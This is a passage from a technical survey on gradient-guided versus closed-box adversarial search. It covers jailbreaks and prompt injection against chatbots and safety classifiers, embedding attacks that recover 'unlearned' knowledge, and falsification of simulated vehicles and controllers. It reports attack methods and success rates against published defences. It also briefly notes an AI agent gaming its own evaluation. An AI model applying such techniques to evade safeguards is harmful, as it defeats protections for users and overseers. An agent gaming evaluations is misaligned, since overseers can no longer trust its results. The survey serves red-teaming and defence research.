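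The quality of the gradient matters more here than in GCG, because the search follows the gradient without comparing candidates. Ciosek and colleagues also tried predicted gradients on embeddings, limiting the size of the change. With a single step on Qwen3-4B, the success rate on HarmBench fell from 12.6% with true gradients to 6.8% with predicted ones. Each attempt was about 12 times as fast, so the predicted gradients still produced more failures per second. On another set of requests with Qwen2.5-3B, the success rate fell from 22% to 4%.

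A failure found this way doesn't show that a user could cause it by typing. The vectors usually match no token, and Biswas and colleagues note that replacing them with the nearest real tokens often weakens the attack. If people can reach the model only through a text interface, the failure is a reason to search harder for a prompt that causes it. When the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can cause the failure directly by feeding in the same vectors.

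Embedding attacks can also recover information that a model was trained to forget. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They optimized the vectors to make the model begin its reply with a helpful opening, and recovered significantly more facts than by asking directly. The openings did not contain the answers, so the answers most likely came from the weights, though some may have been lucky guesses because one correct reply among many attempts counted as a success. Sampling many answers to the plain question, which needs no gradients, was also surprisingly effective.

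An unsuccessful search over embeddings is more reassuring than one over text. Every typed prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so if no sequence of embeddings of a given length causes a failure, no prompt of that length does either. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such sequence exists, but a search over embeddings can take small steps, which makes it less likely to miss one.

### The same kind of model, attacked through text and through images

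Some chatbots accept pictures as well as text. They convert a picture into vectors and pass these to the language model alongside the word embeddings. Users can therefore feed in vectors that no typed word would produce, and a tester can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used ARCA, a descendant of HotFlip, and the relaxation GBDA to search for 30 tokens that would make a chatbot produce a given toxic phrase. On Vicuna, which its developers had trained to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. The researchers also attacked three open systems that accept images, including Mini GPT-4, which is built on Vicuna. Running projected gradient descent on the images for up to 500 steps succeeded every time.

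The comparison is uneven. The image search could change the picture almost without limit, although small changes turned out to be enough, and a picture has far more adjustable numbers than 30 tokens do. Connecting a language model to an image system may weaken its training against toxic output, and the text searches may also have been weak.

To check this, Carlini and colleagues adapted the planted-failure test to the older model GPT-2, using cases with known solutions. After the name "Barack", for example, the model almost always writes "Obama", but it may write a closing bracket instead if an opening bracket comes just before the name. For each of many short texts, they tried up to a million different openings in front of the text and picked out next tokens that the model produced only about once in a million tries. A search passed the test if it found any opening that made the model produce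 the rare token.

| Search | Same number of tokens as the known solution | Ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

A solution existed in every case, but the gradient-guided searches failed to find it in most of them, even with ten times as much room for the opening. GPT-2 has no safety training that could have hidden the solutions. Trying openings without guidance would score 100%, but only because Carlini and colleagues used that method to choose the cases.

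Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would make safety-trained chatbots fail too. Zou and colleagues published GCG the following month, and its results on Vicuna supported the conjecture. The earlier searches had failed on Vicuna mostly because they were weak.

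## Language models: which kind of search finds more failures

Testers can also get past a chatbot's refusals without gradients, by revising their prompts in response to its answers. Language models suit this kind of search better than image classifiers do, because a refusal is readable text and another language model can use it to write the next attempt. In most recent comparisons, closed-box searches did better than GCG, but few of these comparisons used the same budget and goal for both.

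### How closed-box searches choose the next prompt

| Search | How it produces the next attempt | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Puts the request into ready-made wrappers that people wrote | Answers |
| Repeated sampling | Makes fresh random changes to the original request each time | Answers |
| Random search on scores | Changes the current prompt at random and keeps the change if the score improves | Probabilities |
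| Rewriting | Has another language model read the last attempt and the answer, then reword the request | Answers |
| Evolutionary search | Keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model vary the best ones | Answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Adjusts an attacking model's weights so that it writes more prompts like those that scored well | Answers or probabilities |

Random search on scores is the text counterpart of the Square Attack. The score is usually the probability that the target model begins its answer by agreeing to help. Reinforcement learning uses backward passes, but only through the attacking model. From the target, it needs only outputs that can be scored.

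The other searches have trouble when the target refuses every time, because a plain verdict of "failed" doesn't show which attempts came closer to working. The evolutionary search in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a separate critic model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. The rating serves as a rough margin because it can distinguish a flat refusal from an answer that half complies.

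Attacks seem to need far fewer queries when they can read a model's real probabilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*RL-ATTACK*, 2026) attacked classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their attack read the classifiers' probabilities and reduced accuracy to about 2% or lower, using 13 to 16 queries per text on average. Four output-only attacks reduced it to 1.3% to 2.9% but used 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't like for like, partly because the output-only attacks were allowed many more queries.

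### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a forbidden answer. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A filter called PIGuard did better than most, but the evolutionary search still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

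For each of the 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work, so the study did not compare search methods with one another. For 11 of the defences, they didn't choose a gradient search. They used evolutionary search and human testers on eight defences and reinforcement learning on the other four.

Only one defence, RPO, was tested against both gradients and a closed-box style of search. RPO adds an optimized instruction to the prompt. Reinforcement learning got past it 98% of the time, and GCG, which uses gradients, did so 96% of the time. A two-point gap on a single defence is too small to rank the methods. Reinforcement learning also used more than the target's answers here, because its score included the probability the target assigned to the desired text. A tester with output-only access couldn't have computed that score.

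Nasr and colleagues nevertheless call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend searches that work on the text directly. They argue that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects, and that existing attacks are slow and need a lot of tuning. Their own result of 96% is a poor example of this unreliability, although a method can work well on one defence and fail on another.

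Closed-box search seems to have an advantage unrelated to scores, because the language model that writes the attempts can use a written description of a defence. The evidence is one result against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time on a harmless task and compares its actions in the two runs. The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about how the defence worked. The rate rose to 95% when the model that writes the attempts also received the details of the defence. GCG can't use such a description unless a person first turns it into a new loss.

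### People against an automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared the participants with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of a model and a defence. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded. The search succeeded on 69% of the combinations, with up to 800 queries for each.

This compares one run of a program with the combined efforts of up to several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's results also varied a lot from run to run, so several independent runs would probably have raised its score. Longer runs might not have helped much, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

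Human effort is hard to hold constant. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the people who tried the two versions probably differed in skill or persistence, or had learned from earlier attempts.

These results can't show whether people find more failures than a gradient search does, since nobody ran a gradient search on the 29 combinations. Only the developers of Gemini and GPT-5 could have run one on the combinations built on those models.

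### Counting the computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared a gradient search with closed-box searches by how much computing each one needs. They ran GCG, a rewriting method called PAIR and a set of eight templates on ten models, and added up all the arithmetic, including that of the attacking model and of the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful. The unit is the TFLOP, a trillion arithmetic operations. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench:

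| Search | Computation to reach 50% success | Success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| Templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

A second set of 100 requests gave much the same picture, with 482, 48 and 23 TFLOPs.

Little of GCG's high cost comes from the backward pass, as the cost formula in *Risk Under Pressure* confirms. One step of GCG costs

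(128 + 3) · 2NL + answer + judge

where N is the number of weights in the model and L is the number of tokens in the prompt. A forward pass costs about 2NL. The 128 is the number of candidates that the search checks, with one forward pass each. The 3 is the gradient, which Ehghaghi and colleagues deliberately price on the high side, at twice the cost of a forward pass plus half as much again for GCG's extra operations. The gradient therefore accounts for 3/131, or about 2%, of the cost of searching. A version that skipped the backward pass and checked 128 random candidates would cost nearly as much.

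The compute needed to check candidates also creates a gap between methods when failures are easy to find. One of the ten models, the base version of Tulu 3, has had no training to refuse, and all three methods succeeded on every request. GCG still used 59 TFLOPs to reach 50%, against 11 for rewriting and 9 for templates. Part of the gap on Qwen2.5-7B likewise comes from the compute each step takes, and only the rest comes from how hard the failures were to find.

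The same caution applies to how GCG's compute grows with model size. Between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, the compute needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold for GCG and only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much more resistant to GCG. But the larger model has about 15 times as many weights, so checking each candidate takes about 15 times as much compute. The compute for templates grows slowly partly because it includes running a judge of fixed size.

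The comparison's main weakness is that it ran GCG for only ten steps instead of the original 500. With 128 candidates per step, that is 1,280 checks, or half a percent of the original number. Each step changes one token, so at least half of the 20 added tokens are still the placeholders the search started with. The table shows that GCG is a poor choice for a tester with a very small budget, but not how many failures it would find with a normal one.

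### Open-box searches designed by AI agents

*Claudini*, the project in which AI agents wrote new open-box searches, gave each attack far more computation. One test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for safety. The attack had to make the model label a harmful request as safe. On 40 requests that the agents had not used during development, their best method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best of 33 earlier methods given the same computation. The agents' best method came from the second of two independent runs, and the first run produced a different method that reached 75%.

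The other test targeted Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to ignore instructions planted in documents. The attack had to make the model output a particular word instead of doing the user's task. The best method succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method after automatic tuning. On a smaller version with 8 billion weights, the best success rate was 92%.

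The agents can't have fitted the methods in this second test to Meta-SecAlign, because they developed them on other models, with random strings as targets. Most of the improvement came from combining parts of existing methods and adjusting their settings. Late in one run, an agent began to game the evaluation, for example by starting each search from the best text of the previous one. This lowered the loss on the request used for development but didn't help on new ones.

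### Do gradients help little, or have testers used them badly?

One reading of these results is that gradients are a poor guide for text. Pandya and colleagues found that random candidates did as well as gradient-ranked ones on models trained to resist prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues left gradients out of nearly all their tests, which is also consistent with this reading.

On the other reading, gradients are useful, but testers have run gradient searches with poor settings and too little computation. The gains in *Claudini* came largely from better settings, so the earlier methods had been performing below their potential. *Claudini* also allowed far more computation per attack, with 100,000 TFLOPs on the smaller Meta-SecAlign model and a million on the larger one. In the comparison by Ehghaghi and colleagues, GCG had used an average of about 400 TFLOPs when it reached 50% on a model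 of 7 billion weights.

The 100% score on Meta-SecAlign-70B is hard to reconcile with the first reading. The method that achieved it is a continuous relaxation, so it follows the gradient and has no large batch of random candidates to fall back on. It should have failed if the gradients of hardened models carried no useful information.

*Claudini* also compares methods with and without gradients on the same goal at equal computation. On the random-string task, GCG's average loss over five models was 4.43, while the methods without gradients ended between about 10.5 and 15.7. The researchers caution that they removed the parts of some methods that are specific to getting past refusals, so a method that ranks low here may still be good at its original task. The methods also differ from GCG in ways other than lacking gradients, whereas Pandya and colleagues changed only how the search chose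 its candidates.

The same task has a much easier solution, which is to include the target string in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. The prompt had room for 15 tokens, and the target had only ten. Only one of the tested agents, which ran on GPT-5.5, exploited this. It started its search from a prompt that contained the target and reached a loss of 0.04 on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.26 for the best method that Claude wrote. The researchers excluded the trick because they wanted better search methods, but a person with no access to the weights could have thought of it.

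The second reading is therefore better supported for tasks in which the model has to produce exact words, where gradients do much better than blind changes. When the goal is a harmful answer in any wording, a search that uses the meaning of words can often succeed in fewer steps, and the gradient may add little. Consistent with this, an evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues that used no gradients made Meta-SecAlign-70B carry out malicious actions in 96% of cases, with a median of 37 queries.

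In *Claudini*, agents redesigned open-box methods over a hundred or more versions. Nobody has yet done the same with closed-box methods, which would probably improve as well. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined by hand a single rewriting step, random changes and templates, and the resulting method got past GPT-5's refusals 85% of the time within 20 calls.

### Budgets, goals and wording

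The ranking of search methods can depend on what the budget counts. He et al. count calls to the target, because providers limit them and may suspend an account that sends many harmful prompts. Computation is harder to count, since nobody outside the provider knows how much a closed model uses. But a limit of 100 calls would stop GCG before it changed a single token, because in the setup of Ehghaghi et al. it runs the target 128 times to check the candidates for each step. A tester who has the weights faces no such limit and cares about computing time instead.

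Which method finds more failures also depends on the number of calls allowed. He and colleagues compared 11 closed-box methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rewriting method called TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, and repeated sampling on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, repeated sampling succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Over five models, repeated sampling averaged 81.3%, more than six of the seven methods that use an attacking model. A set of eight templates averaged 90.7%. A gradient search that finds more failures than an elaborate closed-box method may therefore still find fewer than a simple one.

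The searches also have different goals. GCG tries to make the model start its answer with a fixed phrase, but the model can still refuse after that phrase. A rewriting method uses the judge's verdict on the whole answer, which is closer to what the tester wants, but the judge's mistakes can mislead the search. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe a request about illegal downloading that, after nine rewrites, had become a harmless question about sharing open-source software. The model answered it, and the judge recorded a success. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but such errors inflate the score of rewriting. They can't affect GCG, because it leaves the request unchanged.

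Reinforcement learning can also exploit a faulty score. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This produced a high score without showing anything about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

Another difference is that GCG usually produces gibberish, while rewriting produces ordinary sentences. Models may react differently to the two whether or not the search used gradients. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 was jailbroken in fewer rounds when the search rewrote the whole request than when it optimized only an added string of tokens. GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so neither search used its gradients. Some of GCG's apparent weakness on strong models may therefore come from the kind of text it produces.

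Safety training can reverse the effect. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on attacks in natural language:

| Search | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on the safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |

The training made rewriting less effective and GCG more effective, and the gap between them shrank from 62 points to 8. The pattern was the same for the second set of requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that GCG's strings lie outside what the model saw in training. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. A developer who tested only with natural-sounding prompts would have recorded an improvement and missed the increased vulnerability to GCG.

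These budgets rarely include human work. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a list of ready-made prompts would count as an attack that needs no computation, however long the prompts took to find. The 22.8 TFLOPs for templates leave out the time people spent writing them, and the figure for rewriting leaves out the training of the attacking model. These omissions are reasonable when choosing a tool to use today, but misleading when judging whether gradients make failures easier to discover.

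### From open models to closed ones

Gradients can still help against a closed model if the failing inputs found on an open surrogate also make the closed model fail. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where it succeeded on 99% of the HarmBench requests. They then tried the same text on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model, and it succeeded on 15% of the HarmBench requests and 6% of the second set. The success rate on Qwen3-8B rose over the first few GCG steps on the smaller model and then levelled off.

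This attempt used little compute, again with ten steps and a single, very small surrogate. But both models belong to the same family, which should make transfer easier than between models from different companies. The methods from *Claudini* work on models that the agents never saw, but they don't solve the problem, because each new search still needs the gradients of its own target. The failing inputs found on one model may not work on another.

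Chen and colleagues tested transfer without using the target's or the surrogate's gradients. They used reinforcement learning to train a small attacking model against Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier, and then ran the attacker on closed models from OpenAI. The attacker changes only a few words of each request. The table gives the share of requests for which a judge, either Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's moderation service, rated the answer unsafe.

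| Target and judge | Attacker before training | Attacker after training | Rewriting (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama Guard 4 | 84.5% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, OpenAI | 38.5% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Llama Guard 4 | 2.3% | 7.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI | 15.6% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

Most of the attacker's success on GPT-3.5-Turbo was there before the training, so the high success rates are not evidence of strong transfer. Learning from the open classifier added about 20 points in one case and 5 or less in the other three. On the newer model, the attack usually failed. The judges also disagree about which attack is better against GPT-5.4-mini. Rewriting scores 15 points higher than the other attack according to Llama Guard 4 and 13 points lower according to OpenAI's service, so a difference of this size between two searches may be due more to the judge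 than to the searches.

Chen and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro because the providers' automated systems may ban an account after a handful of harmful prompts. Good transfer would be most valuable on such models, because a tester could do nearly all the searching on an open model and make only a few calls to the closed one.

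## Vehicles, controllers and game-playing agents tested in simulation

Engineers who test a car or an aircraft controller in simulation usually have a good numerical measure of how close a run came to failure, which testers of chatbots often lack. But the engineers rarely have a gradient, because most simulators are large programs with no backward pass. Some simulators take hours per run, so they compare search methods by the number of simulations each one needs.

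### From a requirement over time to a margin

Engineers write many of their requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. Every part of a statement has a rule for computing its margin:

- "Always" takes the lowest margin over the stated period.
- "Eventually" takes the highest.
- "And" takes the lower of two margins, and "or" takes the higher.
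- "Not" reverses the sign.

One widely used test model simulates a car with an automatic transmission, with throttle and brake as inputs. Its requirement AT1 is that the speed stays below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds. The margin at each moment is 120 minus the speed, so the margin of the whole run is 120 minus the highest speed.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes two runs of a simulated car that must stay below 120 mph for 20 seconds. Seven control points, spaced evenly over 50 seconds, set the throttle, and interpolation fills in the values between them. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the car reaches 119.6 mph within the 20 seconds, a margin of 0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, it reaches 120.2 mph and breaks the limit, a margin of −0.2.

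Even with a backward pass, the gradient of such a margin can be a poor guide, partly because it describes only one instant of the run. This matters little in AT1, but another test model has five cars in a line and requires the gap between the last two to reach 15 at some point in every 30-second window. To break this requirement, the tester has to keep the gap below 15 for a full 30 seconds. The gradient shows only how to narrow the gap at the moment when it is widest. Another moment then becomes the widest, so the search may have to narrow the gap one moment at a time.

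Requirements with an "if" cause a different problem. AT6a states that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 mph for the first four. Under the rules above, this means that either the engine exceeds 3,000 rpm or the car stays below 35 mph. If the engine peaks at 4,200 rpm and the car reaches 30 mph in the first four seconds, the margin is the larger of 1,200 and 5, so the gradient depends only on engine speed. A tester who follows it will slow the engine, which tends to slow the car too and makes it harder to reach the 35 mph that the failure also requires.

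Gear changes add jumps because a slightly different throttle setting can trigger a shift that would otherwise not happen, which abruptly changes the rest of the run. Requirements about the gear itself leave flat regions because the gear is always a whole number. AT51, for example, requires first gear to stay engaged for at least 2.5 seconds whenever the car shifts into it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that the margins of such requirements stay at fixed levels such as 0.5, where the gradient is useless, as it is behind a rounding step.

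Smoothing can help with the single-instant problem. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, replace the lowest of several margins a₁ to aₙ with

−(1/k) · log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ))

where k sets how closely the formula follows the true minimum. If the margins at two moments are 0.4 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.39 with k = 20, and the worse moment has 88% of the influence on the gradient. With k = 2, the value Kötz and colleagues use, the influence is split 55 to 45, but the result is 0.10 instead of 0.4. A low k therefore gives a more informative gradient and a less accurate margin, and the tester has to check every apparent failure against the exact formula.

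### A competition without gradients

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly contest between falsification tools. Eight tools took part, though not every tool covered every requirement. Each had ten attempts at a requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. Some tools train their own models, but judging by their descriptions, none differentiates through the system under test.

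The contest also includes random testing, which shows how much harder some requirements are to violate than others. AT2 requires the engine to stay below 4,750 rpm for ten seconds. Random testing found a violation in every attempt, after an average of 7.6 simulations when tools could choose the form of the input signals and 18.8 when the rules fixed that form. It never found a violation of AT1 under either set of rules.

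Part-X divides up the input space and estimates how much of it fails, which helps explain the difference. With freely chosen signals, the estimated share is between 9% and 18% for AT2 and at most 0.07% for AT1, with 95% confidence. The true share for AT1 is probably lower, because at 0.07%, 15,000 random simulations should have produced about ten failures, assuming they drew on the same signals. AT1's failing region is small because even full throttle takes the car only 0.2 mph over the limit.

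These are some of the results under the fixed signal format. The averages count successful attempts only.

| Search | AT2 broken | Average simulations | AT1 broken | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 of 10 | 18.8 | 0 of 10 | – |
| ATheNA (margin plus hand-written goals) | 10 of 10 | 83.4 | 0 of 10 | – |
| ForeSee (tree search and evolutionary search) | 7 of 10 | 52.4 | 8 of 10 | 472.6 |
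| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 of 10 | 20.7 | 10 of 10 | 30.7 |
| GLLMPro (a language model proposes inputs) | 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 |

On AT2, random testing did better than several more elaborate tools. The signal format can matter as much as the tool. Random testing broke AT51 in one of ten attempts with freely chosen signals and in all ten with the fixed format, where it needed 20.5 simulations on average. The fixed format lets the throttle and brake jump, which presumably makes it easier to force a quick gear change.

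An experiment by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues explains GLLMPro's success on AT1. They built a similar tool and varied the information in the language model's prompt. Given only numbered inputs and the resulting margins, a small model broke AT1 in nine attempts out of ten and needed 25.2 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the requirement and the names "throttle" and "brake", the model succeeded every time and needed 1.4 simulations on average. The names indicate which way to move each input, which is the same information a tester would get from the signs of the gradient.

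The advantage disappears when the names carry little information. One model in the contest is a magnet that a neural network holds in the air, and its only input is the magnet's target position. Within 100 simulations, the language model found a violation of the main requirement in one attempt out of ten. Random testing, which was allowed more simulations, found one in every attempt and needed 38.6 simulations on average.

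### Gradients from a linearized model

Engineers often build their simulations in Simulink, a program where they connect blocks that represent parts such as motors, sensors and controllers. Simulink can linearize a model, that is, compute how the system would respond to small changes at a given moment. In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) use this feature to obtain a gradient without writing down the system's equations.

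Their method first simulates a run and finds the moment t* at which it comes closest to failing. It then linearizes the system at many moments up to t*. Each linearization gives two tables of numbers. A describes how the system's rate of change depends on its current state, and B how it depends on the input. The method then works backwards from t* using

dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀ · λ(t)

where λ(t) measures how strongly a small shift in the state at time t would affect the distance to failure at t*. Finally, it changes the input at each moment in proportion to −B(t)ᵀ · λ(t), moves any value outside the permitted range back to the limit, and simulates again. This is a backward pass in continuous time.

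Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the method on a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, and the tester can vary the steam flow only between 3.99 and 4.01. Each search had 50 attempts of up to 60 seconds. The combined searches began with sampling and switched to gradient steps when sampling stopped making progress.

| Search | Attempts that found a failure | Average simulations |
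|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random testing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 |

Gradient steps alone, started from three different constant inputs, lowered the margin from about 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004 but never to zero. One likely reason is that the method minimizes the squared distance to the failure region, so the gradient shrinks as the run gets closer.

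The condenser is also in ARCH-COMP 2026, with the same requirement and the same range of steam flow. No tool that reported a result for it found a failure, even with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. This is unusually good evidence for the value of gradients, although Yaghoubi and Fainekos could vary the flow more freely than the fixed format allows. Failures can also be found without gradients of the real system. In the 2025 contest, FReaK, which fits a simplified model to recorded runs, broke the requirement in all ten attempts, with an average of 45.1 simulations.

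### Gradients from a differentiable simulator

A tester can also write the simulator so that a backward pass can run through it. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) does this for the movement of traffic around a self-driving car. It searches for traffic that makes the tested car crash while the other cars stay on the road and avoid hitting one another. The search adjusts the steering and acceleration of each of these other cars at 80 time steps, which makes 160 numbers for one car and 640 for four.

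The other cars' movements affect their distance to the tested car directly, by changing their positions, and indirectly, by changing the input to the tested car's software and so how the car reacts. KING's backward pass covers only the direct effect. It treats the tested car's actions as fixed, although the car does react in the next simulation. KING therefore needs gradients of the traffic model but only closed-box access to the driving software.

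Hanselmann and colleagues compared KING with other searches on 240 scenarios, allowing 180 seconds of computing time for each:

| Search | Scenarios with a collision | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| KING | 82.5% | 1.90 |
| Gradients through the driving software as well | 75.8% | 3.27 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| Bandit-TD, which estimates gradients from scores | 29.6% | 4.43 |

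The more complete gradient did worse because each step took longer, so fewer steps fit in the available time. KING's advantage was limited to the harder scenarios. To reach a collision in half of the scenarios, KING took 7.8 seconds on average and CMA-ES took 8.2.

KING also worked on TransFuser, driving software that uses images and laser scans from a simulator with no backward pass. With four other cars, KING caused collisions in at least 80% of scenarios. Not all of these were the software's fault, since in about 20% of scenarios a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the traffic couldn't avoid the crash either. After Hanselmann and colleagues trained the other driving program they tested on a mix of the avoidable crash scenarios and ordinary driving, its collision rate at a separate set of busy intersections fell from 17.5% to 8.1%.

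STRIVE, which appeared at about the same time, needs a differentiable stand-in for the driving software itself. Hanselmann and colleagues do without one, but they suspect that gradients through the driving software will matter more as that software gets better at avoiding collisions.

### Gradients from a learned model

If the simulator can't be differentiated or rewritten, the tester can train a surrogate to imitate it. Kötz and colleagues use a neural differential equation, in which a small neural network takes the current state and input and predicts how fast the state is changing. They train it on a few recorded runs, convert it into an ordinary formula, and give the formula to a solver that uses gradients to look for a failing input. They then try that input on the real system. If the system passes, they add the run to the training data and start again.

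This method succeeded in all ten attempts on the magnet's main requirement, using an average of three runs of the real system. On a version with a looser tolerance, it needed an average of 2.4 runs, while FReaK needed 30.9 or 534, depending on the signal format. On a third requirement, it succeeded in only six of ten attempts, but it was limited to ten runs, while FReaK needed more than 160.

The comparison favours the new method, because it could change the target position every 0.1 or 0.2 seconds. The competition's rules either require jumps to be at least three seconds apart or limit the signal to three constant segments. The failing inputs that Kötz and colleagues found for the first two requirements depend on changing the target rapidly. The team tested only the magnet, which moves smoothly and has nothing like a gear change.

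*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many image tools, on recorded pairs of inputs and resulting runs, so that it can turn random noise into new, plausible pairs. A second network learns to predict the margin, and the gradient of that prediction pushes each pair towards failure as the diffusion model removes the noise step by step. Only the generated input goes to the simulator, so an error in the generated run can waste a simulation but can't produce a false failure.

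DiffTilt worked best where FReaK was slow. The requirement CCx is that every car in the line of five stays more than 7.5 behind the next. DiffTilt broke it in all ten attempts, using 10 to 18 simulations on average, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. On the transmission model, FReaK broke every requirement, but DiffTilt never broke AT1 or the gear requirements AT51 and AT54. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues attribute DiffTilt's failures on the two gear requirements to flat margins.

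These counts leave out the 4,000 recorded runs used to train the diffusion model. The model can be reused for every requirement on the same system, but FReaK averaged only about 350 simulations in total across all six requirements on the five cars. Random testing found a violation of CCx within 1,500 simulations in seven of ten attempts, so 4,000 random training runs would probably contain a few failures. DiffTilt is worth using only when engineers have many requirements to test on one system or already have the recordings.

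### Why long simulations spoil the gradient

Even an exact gradient can be useless in a long simulation because small changes can compound at each step, as they can in image defences that rely on very long computations. If each time step magnifies a small change by 10%, the change grows about 2,000-fold over KING's 80 steps, and by a factor of about 10²⁰⁷ over the 5,000 steps of a 50-second run at 100 steps per second.

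Systems that magnify small changes in this way are called chaotic. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which the state at one step changes with the state at the step before. If multiplying these tables together repeatedly makes changes grow, the gradient also grows and varies wildly between starting points. They describe this failure in physics simulations, in neural networks that process sequences, and in programs that learn how to train other networks.

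A formula with one input shows why such a gradient misleads. Suppose the margin is

m(x) = 1 − x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

The tester should raise x, because the margin falls steadily as x rises, apart from ripples no higher than 0.01. But the exact slope is −1 + 10 · cos(1000x), which varies between −11 and 9 and has the wrong sign at 47% of points. A closed-box tester who compares the margins at x + 0.1 and x − 0.1 always measures a slope between −1.1 and −0.9. In a chaotic system, a closed-box estimate can therefore be a better guide than the exact gradient, and Metz and colleagues list such estimates among the possible remedies. Another is to backpropagate through only a short stretch of the simulation.

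Many control systems are designed so that disturbances die out, which may be one reason why gradients worked on the steam condenser. Systems with collisions, or with many parts that react to one another, are more likely to magnify small changes.

### Failures that needed no gradient

Gradients add little when a system has few inputs. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, consists of 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and outputs either "no conflict" or advice to turn left or right, gently or sharply. One requirement is that the output must not be "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

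Das, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, tested the 45 networks against ten requirements using a sampling search without derivatives. The search found a failure in every case that formal verification tools had reported as unsafe, and it was usually faster than those tools. A gradient search, which was not part of this comparison, might have been faster still, but it could not have saved much time, because measuring all five slopes without gradient access takes only five extra runs of the network.

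Some inputs can't change by small amounts. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole environment as the input. Its search makes local changes to the environment and re-simulates only the part of the run they affect, which saves simulation time without using a gradient. In the paper's tests on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural-network controller, this closed-box method did better than the alternatives.

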